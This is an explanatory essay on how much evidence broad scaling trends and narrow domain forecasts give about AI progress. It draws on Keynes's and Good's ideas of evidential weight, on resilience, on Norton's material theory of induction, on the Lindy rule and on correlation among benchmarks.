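# How much evidence broad scaling extrapolations and narrow domain forecasts give about AI progress

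## Broad and narrow forecasts, and what evidential weight means

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of what future systems will be able to do and when. Forecasters make them in two main ways. A broad extrapolation extends a trend in the general inputs to AI, such as computing power, or in a score that combines results from many fields. A domain forecast covers one field or task and is based on facts about that field.

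Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide an example of broad extrapolation. They combined the results of 179 AI models on 38 tests into one capability score per model, and found that the score of the leading models had risen by about 0.55 units a year. Extending that line gave them a score of around 4.4 for October 2028. OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the best models when they wrote, had about 2.65. For a forecast about a single task, take a question from a 2025 survey: would AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040? These are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a prize of a million dollars. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that one quarter of the experts gave a likelihood of 81% and another quarter only 30%. (Their review, for the research organisation RAND, is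 a secondary source, and by their own account language models drafted most of its prose.)

The score of 4.4 summarises performance in many fields, but we can't tell from it which jobs an AI will be able to do. The mathematics forecast has a clear yes-or-no answer, but that answer doesn't settle what AI will be able to do in any other field.

### Basic terms

Compute usually means computing resources, the hardware and processing capacity needed to build and run AI systems. Developers measure the compute of a training run, the process in which a model learns from data, in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. (FLOP per second, often confusingly written FLOPS, measures speed rather than total compute.) Ho and colleagues, for instance, contrast runs of 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

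Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues estimated it at about a factor of six per year, though their estimates ranged from no improvement to a factor of fifty, depending on which family of models they used. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer quadruples training compute in a year when algorithms become six times more efficient, effective compute rises 24-fold.

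A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a model's error to its size, training data or compute. The error is usually measured on the prediction task the model was trained on, which can be quite different from anything users want done. Researchers therefore test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer distinguish them.

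The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are two common ways to track progress over a longer period. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An AI with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take such a person five hours. In December 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of just under five hours. The ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Ho and colleagues' figure of 0.55 units a year is on a different scale from the ECI, so it is not in ECI points.

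### Two things that "broad" can mean

People who call a forecast broad may mean that it is inferred from broad evidence or that it reaches a broad conclusion. The two vary independently, and every combination of broad and narrow occurs in practice.

| | Broad conclusion | Narrow conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad evidence base** | Ho and colleagues: from pooled scores on 38 benchmarks to a general capability score of about 4.4 in October 2028 | Ho and colleagues: from the same pooled scores to a time horizon of 17 weeks, on a measure built from software tasks, in October 2028 |
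| **Narrow evidence base** | Sarma and colleagues: if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own, general AI is probably nearer than long-timeline scenarios assume | Experts in the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite: from AI's record in mathematics to a 30% or 81% chance of a solved Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 |

The placement of the mathematics forecast is partly a guess, because the survey figures include the experts' probabilities but not their reasons. If an expert answered from the general trend in AI, that answer belongs one row up.

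Broad evidence can also come from sources other than test scores. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, compares the growth of available compute with estimates of the human brain's computing capacity. Its median date for general AI was around 2050. The model uses no benchmarks, but its input and conclusion are both general.

The two cells where base and conclusion differ in breadth are more instructive. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion between pooled scores and time horizons on models that had both. Their forecast of a 17-week horizon, with a wide interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, requires a bridging premise, an added assumption that links a measured trend to a different claim. Here the premise is that the conversion still holds at scores well above those of any model in their data. This premise calls for some care because a single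 number leaves out the strengths of particular models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their pooled scores would predict, and several of them did worse on a benchmark with images. Ho and colleagues note that where such differences matter, extrapolating results on the one benchmark directly may be more useful.

Drawing conclusions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) from software alone also requires assuming that progress there carries over to other fields, such as law and laboratory work. Sarma and colleagues use AGI to mean systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They treat AI completing multiweek software projects as a reason to rethink long timelines, not as a dated forecast. That caution seems right, because software might be an unusually easy case for AI. They also say that AI capabilities in general may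 stay uneven, exceptional in some fields and weak in others.

A forecast's breadth is also different from the amount of data behind it. The pooled score is based on 1,324 benchmark results from many fields, but a single field could in principle supply as many.

### Content and support

A "strong" conclusion can likewise be either of two things. It can have much content, which is to say that it rules out a lot: a precise date has more content than a range of dates. Or it can have much support, in that the evidence makes it probable. Other things equal, more of one means less of the other, and the reason is a basic rule of probability. For any two claims A and B,

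P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Adding a detail to a forecast can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. If A is the original forecast and B is the added detail, P(A) is the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B). P(A and B) is therefore at most P(A), and the two are equal only if A has no chance of coming true without B.

A narrow forecast can be much less probable than a broad one based on the same data, as the figures from Ho and colleagues show. Their 95% confidence interval for the yearly rise runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units, which implies a gain of roughly 1.35 to 2.0 units over three years. If we treat this uncertainty as a bell curve around their central value of 1.65 (a simplification, but adequate here), the probability that the score will gain more than 1 unit is above 99%, while the probability that it will gain between 1.6 and 1.7 is about 23%. Both probabilities assume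 that the trend continues, because the interval covers error in fitting the line but not the possibility that the line bends. Ho and colleagues say it could bend if growth in compute slows or if AI systems speed up AI research.

A very precise forecast may be useful even if it is false. In the printed discussion of I. J. Good's survey *Weight of Evidence*, his fellow statistician Herman Rubin said that a broad enough hypothesis can be true, but one that is too specific must be false, although it may be reasonable to act as if it were true. For example, a planner could use a capability score of 4.4 as a working figure for a given day in October 2028 without expecting the score to be exactly 4.4.

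A broad conclusion can claim more or less than a narrow one, and so be harder or easier to support, depending on how it combines its parts. "AI will outperform humans at every task" is true only if it holds for each task, so adding a task can only lower its probability. A claim that average performance will rise is much less demanding, because the average can rise while some fields stand still. "AI will surpass human experts in at least one field" becomes more probable with each field added.

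The same rule applies when we move from forecasting what AI can do to forecasting what it changes. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and its measurable effects on society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on the labour market until 2045 may both be correct. The economist's major effect requires both the capability and its widespread use, so on the same evidence, the probability of that effect by any given date cannot exceed the probability that both are in place by then.

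### Weight

To compare forecasts, we also need to know how much evidence each rests on, which its probability doesn't show. Two forecasters may both say 60%, one after a quick look at a handful of results and the other after studying years of data. Keynes, in *The Weight of Arguments* (1921), a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability*, used "weight" to mean the amount of relevant evidence, and distinguished it from probability, which reflects the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds to the weight. Keynes illustrated the difference with two urns, one holding black and white balls in equal numbers and the other holding them in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half in either case, but the argument for one half has more weight when the proportions are known.

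Weight in this sense is the same for a claim and its denial, because evidence relevant to one is equally relevant to the other. Greater weight often comes with a smaller margin of error, but it can also come with a larger one. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone will most likely come in the early 2030s, with smaller chances of it coming earlier or later. She then learns that it depends on one large project, which will either succeed by 2028 or set the field back by ten years. She now has more evidence, but her forecast covers a wider range of dates.

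Keynes admitted that he was unsure how much importance to attach to evidential weight, and later writers have not agreed on how to measure it. William Peden notes this disagreement in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, where he discusses Henry Kyburg's proposal to express probabilities as ranges and measure weight by how wide the ranges are.

Good meant something different by weight of evidence, and his version has an exact formula. He took the idea from codebreaking with Alan Turing in the Second World War. Let H be a hypothesis and E some evidence. Then

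weight of evidence for H from E = log [ P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false) ].

The ratio inside the brackets is the Bayes factor. If H and its rival each fix the probability of every outcome exactly, it is a plain likelihood ratio. Otherwise, one has to average over the possibilities each hypothesis leaves open, which requires judging how likely those possibilities were beforehand. Taking the logarithm allows weights of evidence to be added. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial, and the logarithm of the initial odds plus the weight of evidence gives the logarithm of the final odds. Turing's unit, using base-10 logarithms, was the ban. A tenth of a ban, the deciban, corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 5/4, and Good thought it was about the smallest difference in evidence that people can perceive.

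His example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable on the loaded die as on the fair one, so each six adds 3 decibans of evidence for "loaded". Any other number has probability 2/3 on the loaded die and 5/6 on the fair one, a ratio of 4/5, so it subtracts about 1 deciban. Suppose four throws give one six and three other numbers. The net weight of evidence is 0.1 decibans, so the odds hardly change. Keynes would still say that the argument has gained weight, because there are four more relevant observations.

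Good called Keynes's notion "crummy" and compared it to weighing the documents on which the evidence is printed. He suggested that anyone who insisted on a number for it could add up the weights of the separate pieces of evidence, ignoring their signs. For the four throws, that gives about 6 decibans. But the total depends on how one divides up the evidence. If the same four throws are counted as a single piece, the total is 0.1 decibans.

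The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, another discussant of the paper, disagreed with Good about what weight is for. He read Keynes as wanting a rule for when people have enough evidence to stop and decide. Good replied that no measure of evidence can settle this by itself, because the decision also depends on the costs and benefits of further inquiry. A judge who thinks the odds of guilt are a million to one, for example, closes the case because more inquiry would not be worth the time.

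### Resilience, with a worked example

The most practical development of Keynes's idea for forecasting is probably resilience, which is how little a probability moves under new evidence. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, advises forecasters with an uncertain estimate of 0.37 to report that number and say how resilient it is, because replacing it with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" throws information away. They can say how far another hour's thought might shift the number, or attach a standard error, such as 0.1.

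A simple calculation illustrates resilience. Suppose an AI attempts a series of similar tasks, and before the first attempt every success rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely (a uniform prior). After s successes in n attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

| Record so far | Probability of success next time | After three further failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 5 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
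| 300 successes in 500 | 301/502 = 0.60 | 301/505 = 0.596 |

The two records support nearly the same probability. Three failures then lower the estimate from the short record from above 50% to well below it, but lower the estimate from the long record by less than half a percentage point. In the form that Lewis recommends, the estimates before the failures would be 0.57 with a standard error of about 0.17 for the short record, and 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.02 for the long one.

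Good's measure also distinguishes the two records if it is applied to the right hypothesis, such as the claim that the AI's underlying success rate is above one half. With the uniform prior, the odds of this claim start at even. Three successes in five raise them to about 1.9 to 1, or just under 3 decibans, no more than one six from the suspect die. Three hundred in five hundred raise them to more than 250,000 to 1, or about 54 decibans. The weight of a body of evidence therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn, since a long record can add a great deal to the probability of a claim about the rate while adding almost nothing to the probability of the next success.

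The calculation assumes that all 500 attempts test the same underlying rate. If 495 of them came from other kinds of task, the long record would justify high resilience only if we also assumed that those tasks resemble the one in question. A highly resilient probability can also be inaccurate. Scoring rules measure accuracy by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes.

### The question in exact form

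These pieces allow a precise comparison. Let C be the conclusion, E the evidence and A the bridging premise that connects them. Whatever the evidence base,

P(C given E) ≥ P(C given E and A) × P(A given E).

The right-hand side is the support that reaches C through the premise. The relation is an inequality because C might also come true if the premise fails. As an invented example, suppose that C is a claim about software, and that a pooled trend would give C a probability of 90% if its conversion to software tasks held, but that the conversion has only a 60% chance of holding. The guaranteed support is then 54%. The probability of C could be as high as 94% if C would come true even where the conversion fails, but the pooled trend gives no reason to think so. Now suppose that a record of software tasks alone would give C a probability of 75% if its premise held, and that this premise is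 95% likely because the record already concerns such tasks. The guaranteed support is then 71%, and the probability of C cannot exceed 76%. On these numbers, the narrower record gives C more guaranteed support, even though the pooled trend gives C a higher probability when its premise is assumed. The comparison could easily go the other way if the conversion were more likely to hold, or if the record contained only five software tasks.

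Whether a premise such as A deserves 60% or 95% depends on facts about the world, which can't be derived from the arithmetic. The philosopher John Norton holds that every inductive inference depends on facts of this kind. For a given conclusion, we therefore need to ask which evidence base gives more support and how much more a forecaster must assume to reach it.

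## Generality and strength in inductive inference

Suppose a chemist finds that a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C and concludes that all bismuth does. She then finds that a few samples of wax melt at 91°C and concludes that all wax does. Both inferences go from some cases to all, yet the first is so secure that chemistry textbooks rely on it, while the second is weak. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, explains the difference by facts about the two materials. Samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, and there is no reason to expect the next mixture to melt at the same temperature as the last. (The word "generally" matters even for elements, because some, such as sulfur, have several forms with different melting points.)

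Norton uses "induction" to mean any inference whose conclusion goes beyond its premises. He holds that whether an induction is good always depends on facts about its subject matter, never on its form.

### The argument, step by step

*What Powers Inductive Inference?* (Norton, 2018), a draft chapter of Norton's later book, sets out the argument most compactly. Its example is inferring that a place's next winter will be snowy because every past one has been.

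1. The conclusion claims more than the premises. Nothing in the record of past winters guarantees snow next year.
2. For any inference of this kind, there are possible worlds in which it regularly fails. Here, they include worlds with a warming climate.
3. Anyone who makes the inference therefore assumes that the actual world is not one of those. This assumption is a factual claim, and if it is true, it justifies the inference. Norton calls the justifying fact a material postulate.
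4. No single fact can do this for every subject. "Nature is uniform" is false if it means uniform in all respects, and if it means uniform in some respects, it doesn't tell us which.
5. There are therefore no universal rules of induction. In Norton's slogan, "All induction is local."

Norton argues that steps 2 and 3 also apply to a general rule that partly supports an inference, alongside the facts, because such a rule would take us beyond the premises.

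Step 4 is the most open to doubt, because it rests partly on the failure of the rules that philosophers have tried so far. Norton examines many of these rules in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), including rules about repeated experiments, analogy, simplicity, explanation and probability, and finds that each works in some domains and fails in others. He documents these failures well, but as Reiss points out in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?* (2019), they don't prove that no universal rule will ever succeed.

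No such rule seems to be both universal and reliable. Marie Curie isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride, saw that its crystals looked like those of barium chloride, and announced this as a property of radium chloride in general. The rule "some A's are B, so all A's are B" would equally have let her conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris or comes in tenths of a gram. Restricting the rule to properties in which samples are uniform doesn't help without some chemistry, because "uniform" would only mean "such that the rule works". Curie's choice of property was justified because a century of work on crystals had found that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form.

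Norton concludes that the more subjects a rule of inference covers, the less support it can give. This conclusion is about rules, and the facts that replace them can be very general, so it isn't an argument for narrow forecasts. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers found Neptune by calculating where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the observed disturbances in Uranus's orbit. They could be so precise because they had Newton's law of gravitation, which applies to all massive bodies. Norton still counts this as a local inference, because "local" means specific to a subject matter, and a subject matter can be as large as the solar system.

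### Learning more as a way to control risk

Inductive risk is the danger of accepting a false conclusion. Norton advises reducing it by learning more facts about the subject, which serve as further premises and also better justify inferences from the premises one already has. Before Newton, someone who noticed that the tides follow the moon could only guess that the moon caused them. Newton's theory of gravitation made the same observations much stronger evidence for that conclusion.

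Norton describes this as moving the risk from a rule to a fact. Nobody can say how reliable it is in general to infer "all" from "some", but a chemist can investigate whether a substance is an element. In the extreme case, the facts leave no risk in the inference itself. Newton showed that if the sun's pull falls off as 1/rⁿ, where r is the distance from the sun, the long axis of a nearly circular orbit turns at a rate that reveals n. The axes of the planets' orbits appeared fixed, so n had to be 2. This conclusion follows deductively, so all the risk lies in the mechanics that Newton had already accepted. That risk was real, because the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newtonian theory allows, and physicists needed Einstein's theory to explain why.

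A prediction can fail for two different reasons. If a forecaster predicts snow and none falls all winter, she may have made a reasonable prediction in a stable climate and been unlucky, or the climate may have been warming and she should not have made the prediction. One failure is usually not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Grue and the reference class

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same difficulty famous with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time T, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before T. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and so also grue. The rule "some, so all" therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the second implies that any emerald not examined before T is blue. W. V. O. Quine answered that green is a natural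 kind and grue is not. Norton replies that scientists identify natural kinds from the central terms of their current theories, so Quine's answer also depends on facts about the domain.

The problem is just as easy to state with numbers. The series 1, 3, 5, 7 seems to continue with 9, following the formula 2n − 1. But the formula

2n − 1 + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

gives the same first four terms for any value of c, and its fifth term is 9 + 24c, which can be any number we like. Preferring the simplest formula doesn't remove the problem. When a straight line and a more complicated curve fit some data equally well, people usually choose the line, but a relation that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Norton thinks that such choices are good only when they reflect what we know of the process. For a growing population, one would prefer an exponential curve to a fifth-degree polynomial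 that fits as well, because exponentials appear in the laws of growth.

The reference class problem is similar. To estimate a probability from past frequencies, we have to treat the case at hand as a member of some class, and every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies. Reiss gives an example of a medical test that detects 95% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 99% of healthy people. If 15% of the patient's population have the disease, a positive result makes it 94% probable that he does too:

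0.95 × 0.15 / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 0.85) = 0.94.

Now suppose that he is also under thirty, and that only 1% of people under thirty have the disease. The same calculation gives 49%. One possible reason to prefer the narrower class is that it resembles him more closely, but the same reason would favour people under thirty in his town, then those who also share his job, until the class contained only him. Each step leaves fewer cases from which to estimate a frequency. Where to stop depends on which characteristics affect the disease, which we can't work out by arithmetic alone.

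We may not know how to divide up the possibilities. Reiss imagines seeing a black bird of an unknown species on an island, and asks how probable it was, before the sighting, that all birds of that species are black. If the possibilities are equally likely, the answer is one half when they are black and not black, but one sixth when they are six main colours.

### Objections to Norton, and his replies

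Steel (2005), in *The Facts of the Matter*, objects that the central disputes about induction concern normative questions about its proper standards and aims, not facts. Reiss illustrates the point with a dispute between two schools of statistics. Suppose a scientist takes 100 independent measurements, with an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and wants to know whether the true mean is zero. If it is, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 4.6% of the time, which is below the customary 5% threshold. But if she had intended to take another 100 measurements whenever the first 100 missed the threshold, she would have had two chances of a false alarm, with a combined probability of about 8%. A classical statistician would then no longer count the same data as significant. A Bayesian, who updates probabilities by how well each hypothesis predicts the data, would ignore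 her intentions, so the two reach different conclusions even though they agree on what she measured.

*Author's responses* (Norton, 2020) replies that the agreed facts leave out the ones that would justify using either method. Such facts may be missing, in which case one or both methods would be unwarranted. I. J. Good's distinction between evidence and the consequences of acting on it may help more here. How often a scientist should risk a false alarm depends on her aims, but she needs to decide that only when she must accept or reject a claim. If she reports a probability instead, she can leave the threshold to others. This doesn't settle the whole dispute, since Bayesians and classical statisticians also disagree about whether hypotheses should have probabilities.

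Norton treats ethical values in much the same way. One question before the first atomic test was whether the explosion could start a chain reaction that would destroy the planet. Human interests were the reason to ask and mattered to what people should do about the risk, but in his view they had no effect on how strongly the evidence supported the answer.

Reiss agrees with Norton that formal rules fail and that facts matter, but lists six other things that justify inductions: theories, idealisations, purposes, and ethical, methodological and conceptual norms. The first two are the biggest problem for Norton, because scientists often reason successfully from claims that are false or not established. Early crystallographers relied on a false theory that each substance has exactly one crystal form. In the 1940s, the economist Tjalling Koopmans argued that economists needed a theory even to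 decide what to measure about business cycles, although they had not agreed on one.

Norton replies that scientists may reason from an unproven hypothesis, but that they then take on an "evidential debt", meaning that they must establish the hypothesis later. They can also use a false assumption if its falsity doesn't affect the inference. Cosmologists, for example, often treat matter as spread perfectly evenly through the universe. This works for calculating the temperature of the early universe, but not for explaining galaxies, which grew from slight unevenness in the distribution of matter. Norton's reply seems right, but it gives no general way to tell beforehand which falsehoods are harmless, which Reiss regards as the important practical question.

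Another critic, Alan Baker, proposes keeping general rules as defaults, to be used unless there is a reason not to. Norton objects that a default should at least be right most of the time. The rule "all observed A's have been B, so the next one will be" almost always fails if A and B can be anything. It looks reliable because people illustrate it with carefully chosen cases, such as green emeralds.

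Some inductions seem reasonable even though no local facts are available. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, follows Thomas Kelly in considering this the natural place to challenge Norton, but defends Norton against a case of this kind that Richard Dawid constructed.

Norton's theory may also seem to start a regress, since the facts that justify an induction need justifying too. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn argue that this would require ever more general facts and end in a circle. Norton answers that general and particular scientific claims support each other, rather than being arranged in levels of generality. This makes broad evidence harder to separate from narrow evidence. For example, the chemist's conclusion about bismuth is narrow, but it depends on a fact about all elements, which chemists established by studying many of them.

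### Perrin and the case for breadth

The best argument for a broad evidence base comes from cases in which different kinds of evidence agree. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin showed that about a dozen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, gave roughly the same value. This agreement would have been very unlikely if matter were not made of atoms, so physicists took it as strong evidence that atoms exist.

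The methods were largely independent because they used different phenomena, including the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. Each needed its own instruments and its own theory to get from an observation to Avogadro's number. A faulty theory of how air scatters light, for example, would give a wrong value from the sky but would not affect the value from radioactive decay. Several methods did use suspended grains, however, so an error in measuring the size of the grains could have affected all of those methods.

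A rough calculation shows why it matters whether the methods are independent. Suppose that if there were no atoms, each of the eleven later methods would have a one in ten chance of agreeing with the first, independently of the others. The chance of all eleven agreeing would then be 1 in 10^11. If atoms made agreement nearly certain, each method would add about 10 decibans to the weight of evidence, in Good's units, for a total of about 110. But if one shared error could have produced all the agreement, the eleven together would add little more than a single method.

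Norton accepts this kind of argument, and he thinks its force comes from a factual judgement that theories of continuous matter would not reproduce Perrin's results.

Perrin's example shows that broad evidence can support both a precise conclusion, the value of Avogadro's number, and a very general one, that matter consists of atoms. His dozen kinds of observation were enough only because they all estimated the same quantity and each estimate could easily have come out differently. Perrin also needed specialised knowledge for each estimate, so his broad case was made up of many local ones.

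### A rule without domain facts

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post by the writer Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, applies a very general rule to AI. This is the Lindy rule, which is to expect a process to go on for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander was answering people who dismiss trends in AI because all exponential growth eventually flattens. He agrees that growth must flatten, but points out that we can't tell from this when it will. He says the best way to find out is to understand the process. For example, one can forecast an epidemic from how fast it spreads, how likely people are to recover and how many are still susceptible. He recommends the Lindy rule for processes that we don't understand at all.

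He asks the reader to imagine walking past a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. If that time is 100,000 years, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the walker would have to have arrived in the last hour of a 100,000-year cycle. If it is ten minutes, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

To turn this into a formula, assume that the observer arrives at a random point in the life of the process, so that the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Let a be its age. It lasts at least another t years only if its total life is at least a + t, which means that the fraction already over is at most a/(a + t). The chance of this is a/(a + t), and therefore

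P(it ends within t years) = t/(a + t).

For the ten-minute geyser, the chance of an eruption within the hour is 60/70, or 86%. Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so it is seven years old and the formula becomes t/(7 + t). The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The median remaining time is seven years, and the middle half of the distribution runs from 2.3 to 21 years. Any change in the trend's shape counts as an end, including speed-ups as well as slowdowns.

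Alexander writes that the trend should continue for seven more years "on average", but seven is the median. The mean is infinite because the rule gives so much probability to very long durations. If we count every duration over 100 years as exactly 100, the mean is about 19 years, and with a limit of 1,000 years it is about 35.

The rule uses no facts about AI, but it assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment. This is plausible for someone who happens to walk past a geyser but less clear for AI, since people began to ask how long the trend would last because progress had become impressive, which may not happen at a random time. The rule also has a reference class problem. Alexander himself calls the 2019 start date somewhat arbitrary. If we start in 2017, his other candidate, the chance that the trend ends within two years falls to 18%. Someone who thought the present trend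 began only two years ago would put it at 50%.

Norton's reply to Baker applies here too, because Alexander offers the Lindy rule as a default. Norton's warning in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (2021) against calculating probabilities from ignorance also applies. If we have no evidence about many possible outcomes and give each a tiny probability, we become nearly certain that any particular one is false, and Norton considers it a fallacy to get near certainty from no evidence. Under the Lindy rule, the AI trend has a 98.8% chance of surviving another month. That figure is reasonable only if the random-moment assumption is true or we know something about AI.

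The rule is still a useful point of comparison. Alexander argues that anyone who confidently expects AI progress to stall should either offer a model of the process or explain why the rule doesn't apply. The same is true of anyone confident that the trend will last another ten years, because the rule gives only a 41% probability of that.

### What additional facts would do

Suppose a forecaster learns two hypothetical facts: existing contracts for chips and power will keep the AI trend going for at least two years, and limits on investment will end it within ten. If she keeps the Lindy rule's relative probabilities for end dates in that range, her forecast becomes much narrower.

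| | Ends within 2 years | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy rule alone | 22% | 7 years | 2.3 to 21 years |
| With both facts | 0% | 4.8 years | 3.2 to 6.9 years |

The middle half is now about a fifth as wide. But the forecaster has ruled out an end before two years or after ten, to which the Lindy rule alone gave a probability of 63%. If either supposed fact is false, she may be badly wrong, and the table doesn't show this risk. Suppose the contracts claim is 90% likely to be true, the investment claim is 80% likely, and the two are independent. There is then a 72% chance that both are true, so the probability of an end between 3.2 and 6.9 years from now is at least half of that, or 36%. This is still double the 18% that the Lindy rule alone gives to the same period, so uncertain facts can be worth using if the forecaster allows for their uncertainty.

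Facts about chip supply and investment concern particular industries, but they matter for AI in every field because developers use the same chips and money to build models for many purposes. On their own, these facts support forecasts of compute. Forecasts of what models will be able to do also need the premise that more compute will keep improving them.

Alexander notes that researchers keep finding new ways to generate data when existing sources run short, and that nobody knows how long this will continue. How long it continues may well differ between fields. A computer can check many answers in mathematics and programming, which makes it fairly easy to produce new training problems. Producing them is much harder where checking an answer takes a laboratory experiment or years of waiting. A fact about data could therefore justify extending the trend in programming but not in medicine.

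A theory of why scaling works could support AI forecasts in the way that the chemistry of elements supports generalizations about their melting points. It might show which measured improvements carry over to new tasks and larger models, and so justify conclusions about many fields at once. Alexander says the reasons for scaling laws remain entirely opaque, so forecasters who extend the general trend take on an evidential debt, in Norton's sense. Restricting the forecast to one field doesn't remove the debt, because someone who extrapolates programming scores without knowing why they have been rising is in much the same position as a chemist who generalizes about the melting point of wax from a few samples.

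## When trends from many domains count as more evidence

Suppose the forecaster who doesn't know why programming scores have been rising finds that AI has also improved in nineteen other fields. All twenty trends together may be hardly better evidence that progress will continue than the programming trend alone, because anything that slowed one could slow them all. A shortage of chips, for example, might slow progress in law and chemistry as well as in programming. Perrin's dozen estimates of Avogadro's number, by contrast, were so convincing because most of them had separate sources of error.

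### The effective number of cases

Suppose we extend n trends by a year and then record how far each forecast missed. Let every miss have the same variance s², and let ρ be the average correlation between the misses in two different domains. The variance of the average miss is then

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the misses were independent, k domains would give a variance of s²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the number of independent domains that would be worth as much as the n we have:

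effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Effective number for 20 domains | Limit as domains are added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

However many domains are added, together they are worth at most 1/ρ independent domains, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.8, even a thousand domains would be worth only about 1.25 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived such bounds for dependent sources in general and noted that they tend to be low. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, wrote that adding an expert whose errors correlate with those of the existing experts usually contributes very little. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) similarly found that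 averaging more forecasts from professional economic forecasters improved accuracy, but the gains shrank rapidly.

Biologists use the formula when they take many cells from each of a few animals. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions from analysis*, a paper about heart muscle cells, gives the example of 20 cells from each of 10 rats. If cells from the same rat have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 cells give about as much information as 19 independent ones. Benchmarks can cluster in the same way, so ten programming tests may be closer to one independent case than to ten.

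The formula matters when we use curves from twenty fields to predict future progress, or when we're deciding whether twenty successful forecasts from the same year count as twenty successes for the method. A low effective number doesn't weaken the evidence that AI has already improved in those fields.

### What the benchmark data measure

Researchers have studied how AI benchmarks correlate, mostly using principal component analysis, a method psychologists use on human intelligence tests. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. This sum is the first component, and its share of the variance shows how well one number can summarise all the tests. In human testing, the share is typically 40–60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

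For AI models, it is usually higher. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. These models are old now, but one component also dominates in later analyses. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put its share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put it at almost 70%, with up to two further components distinguishable from chance. The lowest figure, about half the variance, is from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used only benchmarks created since 2023.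 All the first component's largest weights were positive, so it still measured how good a model was at most things. The second component was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at operating software but badly at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

These shares depend partly on how many benchmarks go into the analysis. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives 60% with five benchmarks but 51% with forty.

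That expression is the reciprocal of the effective-number formula, with r in place of ρ. But r is the correlation of scores across models, while ρ is the correlation of forecast errors over time, and the two can differ greatly. So when one component has 80% of the variance, we can't conclude that all the benchmarks together are worth 1/0.8, or 1.25, independent cases.

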